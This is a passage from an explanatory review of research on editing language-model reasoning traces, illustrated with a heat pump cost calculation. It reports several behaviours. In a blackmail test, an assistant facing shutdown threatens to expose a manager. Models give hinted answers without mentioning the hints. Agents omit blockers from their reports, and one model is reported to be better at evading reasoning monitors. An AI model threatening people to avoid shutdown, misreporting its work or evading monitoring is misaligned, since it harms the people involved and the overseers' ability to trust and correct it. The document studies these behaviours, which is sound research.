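| 2 | Partial result | 12,000 / 3 = 4,000 kWh of electricity | 1 |
| 3 | Premise | Electricity costs 0.20 per kWh | None |
| 4 | Partial result | 4,000 × 0.20 = 800 a year | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Premise | Heating with gas costs 900 a year | None |
| 6 | Final result | 900 − 800 = 100 a year saved | 4 and 5 |

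A user who doubts the saving clicks on step 6 and follows the highlighted links back through step 4 to the price. They attach a comment to step 3: "My bill says 0.30 per kWh." The software sends the model this comment and the steps before the mistake, and the model rewrites the rest. If the model uses the comment, the running cost becomes 1,200 and the pump loses 300 a year.

This protects steps 1 and 2 but not step 5. The gas cost in step 5 doesn't depend on the price of electricity, but the model has to write it again because it comes after the correction, and it might now estimate 950 instead of 900. The interface has the information to avoid this, since the links show that step 5 doesn't use step 3, but it uses them only for highlighting.

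Schröppel tested the design in an online experiment, excluding people who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. Of the 80 people who remained, 37 saw labeled steps and 43 saw ordinary ones. Everyone checked four solutions by Llama 3.3 70B, two of which were wrong. If they judged a solution wrong, they described the mistake and the model tried again.

| Measure | Labeled steps | Ordinary steps | Significant difference |
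|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 | No |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% | No |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% | No |

People liked the labeled steps more but showed no sign of doing better with them. Someone guessing at random would judge half the solutions correctly, so neither group did very well. The last row covers only people who recognized at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of the 37 with labeled steps and 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones. With so few people, the gap between 36% and 60% could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that labels help users make corrections. Schröppel suggests that the longer text may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure.

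### Pruning a graph or editing in conversation

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) displays the model's reasoning as a graph that the user can change in three ways. Flagging a step marks it as wrong and keeps it out of the next prompt. Pruning removes a step and any later steps that build on it. Grafting adds the user's own step after a correct one. The software then sends the model the valid steps leading up to the new one and asks it to continue from there.

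In the paper's example, the model correctly counts 98 legs on a farm's cows and chickens, then adds two for the farmer. The user prunes that step and has the right total in less than 15 seconds. Pruning works well here because the mistake comes at the end. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the graph is a single line of steps, so pruning step 3 of the heat pump calculation would also delete the gas cost.

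In the study, which had 24 participants, reported accuracy with Llama 2 70B rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 68% to 92% on a set of planning tasks. People in the comparison group could read the reasoning, but could only accept the answer or generate a new one. The results therefore show that letting people correct a model helps, but not that a graph works better than an ordinary reply pointing out the mistake. Participants could also do the arithmetic or supply missing facts themselves, so some of the improvement reflects what they knew.

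*Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) needs no special interface. It provides a prompt that tells the model to number its steps, ask whether the user wants to change any of them, and wait for approval before answering. After a change, the model should recalculate only the steps that depend on it. Anyone can paste such a prompt into a chat product and then write "replace step 3 with 0.30 per kWh". The model should then redo steps 4 and 6 and leave the gas cost alone.

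However, the model itself determines which steps depend on which, and no software checks the result. Yoo's only worked case is a conversation about how language models can treat minority dialects fairly. When the user revises step 4, the model also rewrites steps 5 to 9. Because the question is so open, it is hard to say whether all those changes were necessary. Yoo gives no measurements and ran no user study. The original steps also stay in the conversation, so the model still has the old price in its context.

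### Turning an edit into a new prompt

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, start from a familiar frustration. A user points out a mistake, the model agrees, and then it makes the same mistake again. The researchers suspect that the old text pulls the model back toward its old answer, so their system doesn't ask it to continue that text. The user edits the response as they would a document with tracked changes, and the software builds a new prompt:

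1. A program compares the two versions and splits the response into the text before the edit, the edit itself and the text after it.
2. In the text before the edit, it removes filler phrases and masks the numbers, so that the model has to work them out again.
3. It puts asterisks around the edit.
4. It deletes the text after the edit, apart from any headings.
5. A second model, which the researchers call a reprompter, condenses the result into a short outline. The system sends this outline to the first model with the original question, in a new session.

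This removes the old running cost of 800 along with the old conclusion, but it also removes figures the user wanted to keep. In a physics example from the paper, a line giving an object's weight as 10 newtons becomes an instruction to get its weight. This is harmless when the question states the weight. In the heat pump example, though, the model may have estimated the 12,000 kWh of heat itself and could arrive at a different figure the second time. The user can prevent this by including the figure in the question or the edit.

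The paper's headline results are a gain of over 25% in correction success and a saving of about 40% in tokens. Both are relative to correction by dialogue, in which a follow-up message describes the mistake. The 25% is an average relative increase, so it doesn't mean 25 percentage points. Some of the underlying figures are as follows:

| Measure | Dialogue | Deep Interaction | Gain in points | Relative gain |
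|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics corrections that worked | 55.2% | 72.2% | 17.0 | 31% |
| Corrections that worked with GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% | 11.6 | 17% |
| Hard science and mathematics questions solved after one correction | 65.2% | 74.9% | 9.7 | 15% |

The first two rows show how often, after a correction, the model got the targeted step right. The last row includes the 54% of questions that the model solved without help. The paper's introduction describes the gain as "over 25% higher accuracy", which is misleading because the share of questions solved rose by much less.

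The token saving depends on how the dialogue method works. In these tests, the dialogue method sent the model the full, uncompressed conversation with every new message, while Deep Interaction started afresh each time. The saving would be smaller compared with a chat product that shortens old messages. The comparison also covers only questions that the model eventually solved, so it leaves out the tokens used in failed attempts.

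Most of the corrections came from a simulated user called QAgent, a model-based program that can see the correct answer. The researchers compared it with university students on 200 questions that the model had initially failed. Within four rounds, the students' corrections led to 172 correct answers and QAgent's to 150, so the simulation doesn't seem to exaggerate what capable people can achieve. But someone asking about a heat pump can't see the correct answer, and the tests mainly show how well a model responds once someone knows what the mistake is. In a preliminary user study, each edit took 28% less time than a correction by dialogue, and people rated their satisfaction at 8.5 for editing and 7.1 for dialogue.

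Zhou and colleagues also compared their system, Deep Interaction, with Interactive Reasoning, the approach used in Hippo. Interactive Reasoning was ahead by 0.1 percentage points after four rounds. After five, Deep Interaction had solved 96.8% of the questions and Interactive Reasoning 96.1%. Rewriting the user's edit as a new prompt may therefore add little to what the user can achieve by editing the reasoning directly.

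### What a second model can lose

A second model that rearranges the reasoning can introduce mistakes. Lee and colleagues measured how well models reconstruct the structure of a trace. People labeled the steps in 31 traces and marked which steps were connected, and how. The researchers then scored several models against these labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.865 for step types but only 0.646 for links, achieved by a different model. The human annotators agreed closely about the links, so vagueness in the task doesn't fully explain the low score.

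In the heat pump example, a missing link between steps 3 and 4 would hide the fact that the saving depends on the price. The user could follow every link back from the conclusion without reaching the mistake. A tree like Hippo's could also put the price under a general heading such as "energy markets", far from the running cost. The user might then collapse that branch, taking it for background.

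Good links would be valuable because most errors in a trace don't affect the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to it, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer, so a user who corrected every error would waste a lot of effort. These percentages are estimates, because they come largely from links drawn by a model.

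The reprompter in Deep Interaction can distort the user's correction when it rewrites the prompt. GPT-4o rated 87.2% of 617 rewritten prompts as faithful to the correction. In the other 79 cases, the first model received something different from what the user had intended, and the correction succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% when the rewriting was faithful. Users who can't see the rewritten prompt may conclude that the model ignored them.

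Software developers have similar doubts about a model's descriptions of its own work. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the agents' summaries and preferred evidence of what the agents had done. The researchers' tool, VibeTrace, displays recorded actions such as commands and code changes. The user can go back to an earlier action, add a correction and continue from there, without repeating work that was fine. This is easier to do reliably for an agent than for a reasoning trace, because each command is already a separate event.

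Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose keeping the original trace next to every edited version and showing the user exactly which text the model is about to receive. So far their prototype only displays and navigates the reasoning, and they are still evaluating it. The preview addresses a problem that any of these tools can have, which is that text deleted on the screen may remain in the context as part of a summary, an earlier answer or, with a commercial model, the encrypted copy of the reasoning. Even a careful edit can leave enough information for the model to recover what was deleted. If the user deletes only the price of 0.20 per kWh, the remaining steps still show that 4,000 kWh cost 800, and the model can work out the old price from those two numbers.

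## Whether correcting a step changes the answer

Someone running an open-weight model can easily change 0.20 to 0.30 in a reasoning trace. The model then writes the remaining steps and the answer, and nothing forces it to use the new price. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a common way to test what happens next. The researchers take a trace that led to a correct answer, alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. They distinguish three outcomes:

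- **Error propagation:** the model builds on the altered step and gives a wrong answer.
- **Self-correction:** the model repairs the altered step and gives the right answer.
- **Silent bypass:** the model gives the right answer without using the altered step or commenting on it.

These tests put an error into correct reasoning, while a user wants to put a correction into faulty reasoning. The correction needs to carry through to later steps, as an error does when it propagates, so that changing step 3 of the heat pump calculation also changes steps 4 and 6. Self-correction and silent bypass normally protect a model from mistakes in its trace, but here they could bring back the false saving of 100.

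### Adding text to the reasoning

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* defines an edit as the output of a function. Let x be the user's input and r the part of the trace that the model has written so far. At each token, the function has two possible results:

- intervene(x, r) = no intervention, and the model writes its next token as usual
- intervene(x, r) = r̃, a new text that replaces r and from which the model continues

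The new text r̃ can be the old trace with a sentence added at the end, or a rewrite of the trace. In the simplest form, a program adds text when certain trigger words appear. For example, when the trace ends with "0.20 per kWh", it could add "But the bill says 0.30, so I should use that."

The researchers tested the method on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as not using commas. They placed a reminder of the rule at the start of the trace, in the model's own voice. Compared with the plain prompt, this raised the share of answers that followed every rule by 3.0 points for QwQ-32B and by 5.0 to 6.7 points for three versions of DeepSeek R1. For the largest of those three, the gain over a prompt that already repeated the rule was only 1.9 points. A user of an ordinary chat product could probably get most of the benefit by typing the reminder into the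 prompt.

In tests on harmful requests, a sentence reminding the model to be responsible had more effect at the start of the trace than in the middle or near the end. The researchers suspect that reasoning becomes harder to redirect once it has gone the wrong way for long enough. Their attention maps show the model attending mostly to its own trace and much less to the prompt. This gives an inserted sentence more influence, but it should do the same for any old text that the user leaves in place.

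*ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for a good opening sentence. A model proposes several, a program scores them on a set of tasks, and the model combines and varies the best ones. This raised the IFEval score of the largest R1 version by 6.4 points, more than handwritten reminders did in the same tests. But the search needs many scored examples, which a person with one question about heating doesn't have.

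All these reminders agree with the user's prompt and come before the model makes a mistake, whereas a correction to step 3 has to contradict something the model has just written.

### Edits the model would not have written

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested edits that go against the direction of the reasoning. To separate each sentence's effect from chance, the researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence in a trace and compared how often each outcome occurred.

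In the researchers' main test, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be shut down. It can find private information about the manager responsible, and some traces end with a threat to reveal it. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or an alternative, and measured how much less often the model made the threat.

They compared two ways of obtaining these sentences. An off-policy edit is text that the model would probably not have written at that point. The researchers wrote some of these edits by hand and took others from another model's trace or from a different run of the same model. For an on-policy replacement, they had the model write many possible next sentences at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. A program judged the meaning by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for sentences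 with similar meanings.

Most of the off-policy edits had almost no effect on the rate of threats. On-policy replacements had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the threats. In the text immediately around each insertion, the results differed between the blackmail test and a set of mathematics problems. The table shows how often the model carried on as if the inserted sentence weren't there.

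| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail test | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| On-policy replacement | 11.4% | 32.3% |

Models ignored handwritten sentences the least in mathematics. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on the surrounding text. On-policy sentences still had the largest average effect, but only slightly, scoring 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5 against 3.49 for handwritten ones. Correcting a price is more like correcting a calculation than persuading a model not to blackmail someone, so the near-zero effects in the main test may understate how much a correction would change the heat pump user's answer.

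The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how natural a sentence sounds. A handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, while a sentence the model writes can address the particular plan in its reasoning. Some of the advantage may come from that difference.

To correct the price with an on-policy replacement, software would have the model write step 3 many times and keep a version that uses 0.30. This works only if the model sometimes writes 0.30, and without the bill it may always write something close to 0.20. Attaching the bill to the question first would make the model more likely to write 0.30, and might make the replacement unnecessary. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates many continuations and discards most of them.

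### Deleted ideas that return

Deleting a sentence doesn't guarantee that its content stays out of the trace. Macar and colleagues measure this with resilience, the number of times an idea comes back after its removal. They calculate it as follows:

1. Remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the removed one.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, and repeat the process from the new sentence.
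4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the user deletes "Electricity costs 0.20 per kWh". The model writes "I'll assume a typical price of 0.20", and the user deletes that too. The model then writes "At 0.20 per kWh, the pump costs 800 a year to run." After a third deletion, it writes that it needs the price. The idea came back twice, so its resilience is 2.

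Ignoring this can make an important sentence look unimportant. If the model simply restates the price, deleting it leaves the answer unchanged, and an observer might conclude that the price didn't matter. To avoid this, the researchers also calculate a sentence's effect using only continuations in which its idea never returns:

effect = D[p(outcome, idea absent throughout) ‖ p(outcome, sentence present)]

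D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. In the blackmail test, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

A user trying to correct a calculation should therefore replace a wrong figure instead of just deleting it. The model needs a price to calculate the running cost, and if the user deletes 0.20 without supplying another figure, the model is likely to use 0.20 again.

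### Why the old conclusion can survive a new price

A replacement can also fail, most simply because the old steps are still there. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this with two small Qwen models that had to tidy files without moving any that were locked. They used pairs of situations that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the models wrote their own reasoning, they never moved the locked file. When Qwen3-8B was instead given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs.

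Replacing the whole trace had a strong effect, but editing only the statements about the lock changed the model's decision to move the file in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the old conclusion and plan, which were still in the rest of the finished trace. The heat pump user therefore has good reason to delete the old steps 4 to 6 as well as change step 3.

After the deletion, the model still needs to reason before it answers. In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table showing which files were locked, placed directly before its command. The model broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it had neither a table nor reasoning, 32% when it had the table, and 6% when it wrote its own reasoning. Having the right fact in the context helped much less than working through its consequences. For a user, this means letting the model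 recalculate the running cost after the new price instead of asking for the answer immediately.

A second cause is that the model may reject the correction. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted seven kinds of text, including false facts, wrong steps, random characters and Wikipedia passages, into the traces of nine open-weight models. They used only problems that all the models could normally solve, and generated eight continuations after each insertion. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer.

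The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. A classifier labeled 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces as expressing doubt. This share rose sharply after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery usually made the reasoning longer. For seven of the nine models, a false fact made the trace 11% to 21% longer.

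This habit could undo a user's edit as well as an error. The model wrote "Wait" even after a correct step from another model, although it then checked the step and accepted it. Such a check works in mathematics because the problem contains everything needed to test a claim, but checking the price a household pays requires outside evidence, such as a bill. If the context includes an old web page listing 0.20 and no bill, the model might write "Wait, the page lists 0.20" and return to the old figure. A correction is therefore safer when the context also includes the evidence for it, because the same check then supports the user.

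The model's expressions of doubt are still worth keeping. When another model paraphrased the trace without changing its meaning, the share of doubtful sentences in the continuation fell to 7.6%, and the final answers became less accurate. An interface that rewrites the reasoning in smoother language before returning it to the model could have the same effect.

The third cause is silent bypass, in which the model answers without using the edited calculation. It may rely instead on a general association between heat pumps and saving money, learned from many of its training texts. To measure how often this happens, researchers need tasks in which each edit has exactly one correct effect on the answer.

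### Tasks in which the steps determine the answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses four such tasks. In each, the model writes an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and then an answer that a program could calculate from it. In the grading task, the model marks each item on a checklist for a chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In one case, the model marked seven items as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of those items to false, and the model correctly gave a 6.

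They tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. Let m be the structure the model wrote, y its answer, and C(m) the answer that the structure implies. The researchers replace m with an edited version m*, leave the question unchanged, and obtain a new answer y*. They then calculate two scores:

- F_ID = the share of cases in which y = C(m)
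- F_Strong = the share of cases in which y = C(m) and also y* = C(m*)

F_ID measures whether the model's answer agrees with its own structure, which could happen even if the model worked out the answer separately. F_Strong also requires the answer to change correctly after the structure is edited. A third score counts only whether the new answer matches the edited structure. The table gives the averages for all 12 models.

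| Task | What the researchers edit | F_ID | Match after the edit | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True or false items | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Fact checking | Yes or no answers to sub-questions | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Checking a statement against a table | A query that searches the table | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Predicting a program's output | The value of a variable | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

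Somov and colleagues report an average gap between F_ID and F_Strong of around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the tasks, and say that fact checking falls from about 0.72 to 0.49. These averages match their detailed results only without the largest model, Qwen3-235B. With all 12 models, the three average gaps are 18, 24 and 24 points.

The gap does not directly measure how often models ignore an edit. F_Strong can never be higher than F_ID, and a model that makes occasional mistakes will score lower when it has to be right twice. How often the answer matches the structure after the edit is closer to what a user wants to know. That rate was about the same before and after the edit in the grading task, and higher after the edit in the table task.

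Models show clearer signs of bypassing the structure when they check facts or predict a program's output. In both tasks, they can often find the answer directly from the evidence in the prompt or from the program itself. Qwen3-235B's output predictions matched its own record of the variables 74% of the time, but matched the edited record only 17% of the time. Greater ability can therefore make a model less responsive to edits by giving it another way to reach the answer.

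The heat pump question could resemble either kind of task. If a price appears only in the trace, the model has to use the trace, as it uses the checklist in grading. If an attached document also gives a price, the model can calculate the running cost from that document and ignore the trace.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that repaired one. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to correct a model, but the two kinds of edit were tested on different examples. The researchers could only repair structures that the model had got wrong, and those examples were probably harder.

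These models also could not reason after the edit, because the edited structure came immediately before a phrase such as "Final grade:" and the model had to fill in the result. The researchers had switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode to make the comparison fair. The scores therefore apply best to systems that fill in a form and then give a verdict. A reasoning model that continues from an edited step could do better, as the file experiments suggest, or it could write "Wait" and reject the edit.

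### Getting the answer to follow the edit

Of the three remedies Somov and colleagues tried, the most effective was having a program calculate the answer. The model passes the edited checklist, query or record of variables to a tool, and the tool's result counts as the answer. Across eight models, this reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most cases. Two small models still had gaps of 26 and 18 points on the grading task because they had trouble writing correct requests to the tool.

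In the heat pump example, the model could supply the heat demand, the pump's efficiency, the electricity price and the gas cost, and leave the arithmetic to a spreadsheet or a short program. If the user changes the electricity price to 0.30, the program will always calculate a loss of 300. The model only has to copy the right number. This also works in commercial chat products that can run code, where the user can't edit the hidden trace.

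Stronger instructions were less reliable. The strongest prompt told the model to treat the edited structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even when it contradicted common sense. Qwen3 8B's F_Strong score rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact checking. CoT-Control also showed that models are poor at following rules about how they reason, so an emphatic instruction is not a dependable way to make an edit change the answer.

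The third remedy was preference training. The researchers trained a model to prefer a response that followed the edited structure over one that kept the original answer. This raised Qwen3 8B's F_Strong score from 0.52 to 0.73 in grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 in predicting a program's output. On fact-checking, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its F_Strong score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. A model can evidently become much better at a task without becoming easier to correct. Users can't apply this remedy in a single conversation, since it changes the model's weights.

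### Whether models notice an edit

If a model could tell that someone had changed its reasoning, it might distrust the change. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. They modified half of the reasoning traces and asked the models to identify which ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

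The models were generally only slightly better than chance at spotting changes in their own reasoning when the prompt warned that there might be some, and no better than chance without a warning. They often didn't notice even when the second half of a trace had been deleted. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they don't appear to recognize their own way of reasoning.

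In a further test, the researchers told the models that a change had been made and asked them to find it. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models located a deleted or reworded step less than 10% of the time. They found an inserted step that had nothing to do with the problem between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. In a related test, when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, the models did well below chance at telling whether anything had changed.

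Even so, a user's correction may not survive, because a model can reject a statement that looks wrong without recognizing that someone else wrote it. When the models in von Recum and colleagues' tests wrote "Wait", they typically went on as if they had caught their own mistake. Napa and colleagues didn't test a plausible change to a single figure, such as replacing 0.20 with 0.30. They couldn't test the leading commercial models because those don't accept such edits.

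### Running each step separately

An older design avoids many of these problems by dividing the steps among separate calls to a language model instead of putting them all in one trace. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes programs of this kind that the research organization Ought built to answer questions about scientific papers. When the question is what placebo a medical trial used, for example, one call finds the relevant section of the paper and another reads the answer from it.

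A developer improves the program in a cycle:

1. Divide the task into a few simple calls.
2. Run the program on examples with known answers.
3. Find the wrong answers and inspect the calls that led to them.
4. Fix the faulty call, for instance by rewriting its prompt or dividing it into smaller calls.
5. Run the program again.

For the third step, Ought built a tool called ICE, which records the input and output of every call. If the program names the wrong placebo, the developer can see whether it chose the wrong section or misread the right one. The researchers compared the improved programs with simpler ones on papers they had not used during development.

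| Task | Simpler program | After iterated decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assessing whether participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

A heat pump program built this way might use one call to estimate the heat demand, another to find the price of electricity and a third to estimate the cost of gas, with ordinary code doing the arithmetic. If the second call returns 0.20, the user can replace it with 0.30 and rerun only the code. The gas cost stays at 900 because the third call isn't rerun. The code receives the new price but not the old reasoning, so it can't copy the old running cost of 800.

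However, Ought designed the process for a developer who has the right answers and is improving the program for future questions, whereas someone asking about a heat pump wants to fix one answer without knowing what it should be. Someone also has to divide up the task in advance, which is worthwhile for a question that thousands of people ask but not for one that comes up once. And if the last step is another model call, for example to recommend whether to buy the pump, that call could receive the correct loss of 300 and still recommend buying it.

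## Whether the stated reasoning explains the answer

If a model calculates that a heat pump would result in a loss of 300 but still recommends one, something other than that calculation must have influenced the recommendation. For example, the user may have mentioned wanting a heat pump. The model's stated reasoning can omit this influence even if it contains no mistakes.

### What faithfulness means

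*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the faithfulness of a reasoning trace from its validity. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what produced the answer. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. Plausibility is a third property and depends only on how convincing the trace looks to a reader. The table gives four ways a model could arrive at an answer about the heat pump.

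| What produced the answer | What the trace shows | Faithful | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation with 0.30 | The same calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A calculation with 0.20 | The same calculation | Yes | No | No |
| A loss of 300 copied from a similar case online | A calculation with 0.30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user's wish for a heat pump | A calculation with 0.20 | No | No | No |

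All four traces could look equally plausible. The user can use a bill and a calculator to check whether the steps and the answer are correct, but not whether the trace is faithful.

Researchers test faithfulness in three main ways. They add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning trace mentions it, corrupt or shorten the trace and check whether the answer changes, or check whether the model's activations already predict its answer before the trace ends.

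In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer could change a model's choice without being mentioned in its explanation. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that answers could stay the same even after substantial changes to the reasoning, such as added errors. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained to write long reasoning traces also failed to mention hints they had used.

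### Hints that go unmentioned

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports 9,154 trials with 11 models. In the main experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint was either a tag marking that answer as verified or a remark that a user who is usually correct believed it. A program searched each response for words related to the hint. The models then had to say whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them.

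When given ordinary instructions to think step by step, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, but when asked afterwards, they said they had noticed it in 99.4%. GPT-5.2 mentioned hints 2.0% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 48.5% of the time. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

The evidence doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that models see the hints and choose not to report them. The follow-up question told the models what to look for, and the hint was still in the context, so a model could have found it then even if the hint hadn't influenced the original answer. Mehta acknowledges that the leading question may have inflated the 99.4%.

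An explanation that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model explained the term correctly and didn't mention the tag. If the tag had no effect on the answer, the explanation didn't need to mention it.

Giving the hinted answer without mentioning the hint is more serious, and models did this in 382 of the 5,788 main trials. In about a third of the main trials, the instructions told the models to report any hints, and they always did. The 382 cases therefore make up 10% of the other 3,819 trials. Some may be ordinary mistakes, since a model can pick the same wrong answer without being influenced by the hint. The paper also classifies 317 of the 382 as denials in the follow-up, although the models denied noticing a hint only about 33 times in these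 trials. This may be because they admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

A separate experiment compared seven types of hint. The table shows four of them.

| Hint | Model mentions it | Model gives the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook gives this answer | 71.8% | 40.9% |
| An expert chose this answer | 56.4% | 14.5% |
| A user who is usually correct believes it | 43.6% | 45.5% |
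| A tag marks it as verified | 40.0% | 15.5% |

Hints about the user's belief had the largest effect. The paper's abstract describes these as the hints models report least, but the models mentioned three of the other types less often. Someone who says they have almost decided to buy a heat pump and then asks about it gives the model a similar hint.

Telling a model to report all hints is not a good remedy. In one test, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with this instruction, and the model gave the hinted answer more often (53.2% of the time, up from 29.5%), though differences between the questions may explain some of the change. When the questions contained no hints, the program, which searched for the word "hint", still recorded one in 68.2% of responses. The true rate of false reports may be lower, because the program could have counted a sentence such as "I see no hints". A user who wants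 to know whether their preference affected the answer can instead ask the question several times in new conversations, with and without the preference, and compare the answers.

### What the answer leaves out

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports separately how often models acknowledge a hint in the reasoning trace and in the answer.

| Model | Reasoning trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
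| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints in only 32.3% of Mehta's ordinary trials. The two studies used different methods, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models' behavior. Even so, the table shows that a trace can mention an influence that the answer omits, so people who see only the answer or a summary may never learn of it.

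An answer can also omit what went wrong while an agent was working. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests these models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, though they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior.

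Suppose a user asks an agent to take the electricity price from a bill, but the file won't open. The agent assumes a price of 0.20 and reports a saving of 100. If it doesn't mention this, the user will assume the price came from the bill. Asking for a list of any files the agent couldn't read makes such an omission harder to overlook.

Reading the trace might reveal the missing file, but this may become less reliable as models change. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though it can still catch some sabotage attempts.

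### Whether the model uses the steps it writes

Editing a reasoning step shows whether the answer responds to the new text. It doesn't prove that the model was using the old text, because the edit may change how the model proceeds. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) therefore uses activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged and replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another.

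Their tasks consisted of linked facts about invented words. The model had to follow between two and six links, stating the result of each one, so it couldn't rely on facts from its training. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers ran the model on the original facts and kept the run if the answer and format were correct.
2. They changed one fact so that one step should have a different result, ran the model again, and saved its activations at the words stating that result.
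3. They returned to the original run and inserted the saved activations where the model stated the original result.
4. They let the model continue and checked whether it gave the answer implied by the changed fact.

In the heat pump example, the trace would still read 0.20, but the activations at that point would come from a run with a price of 0.30. If the model then gave a running cost of 1,200, it would have to be using the information in those activations.

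With Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases. Inserting the same activations at a random position produced the predicted answer in 11.3%. Patching the original fact in the prompt produced it in 83%, which is a rough upper limit for the method. So the model was using most of the steps it wrote.

Editing the text had a larger effect than patching, producing the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When the researchers tried both methods on the same step, 111 answers changed as predicted only after a text edit and 14 only after patching. The gap between the methods was 20 points for tasks with two links and 7 points for tasks with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, especially on easy tasks.

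But a step that failed the patching test may still have contributed to the answer, because the researchers changed the output of only one layer at a time. Earlier layers still held the old result, and the model could draw on them when writing later tokens.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's answers depended less on its reasoning steps. The predicted answer appeared in 68.4% of cases with two links and 29.7% with six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are small and the tasks are artificial, so the results are weak evidence about a large commercial model, which may have learned a great deal about heat pumps in training.

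### When the answer is settled

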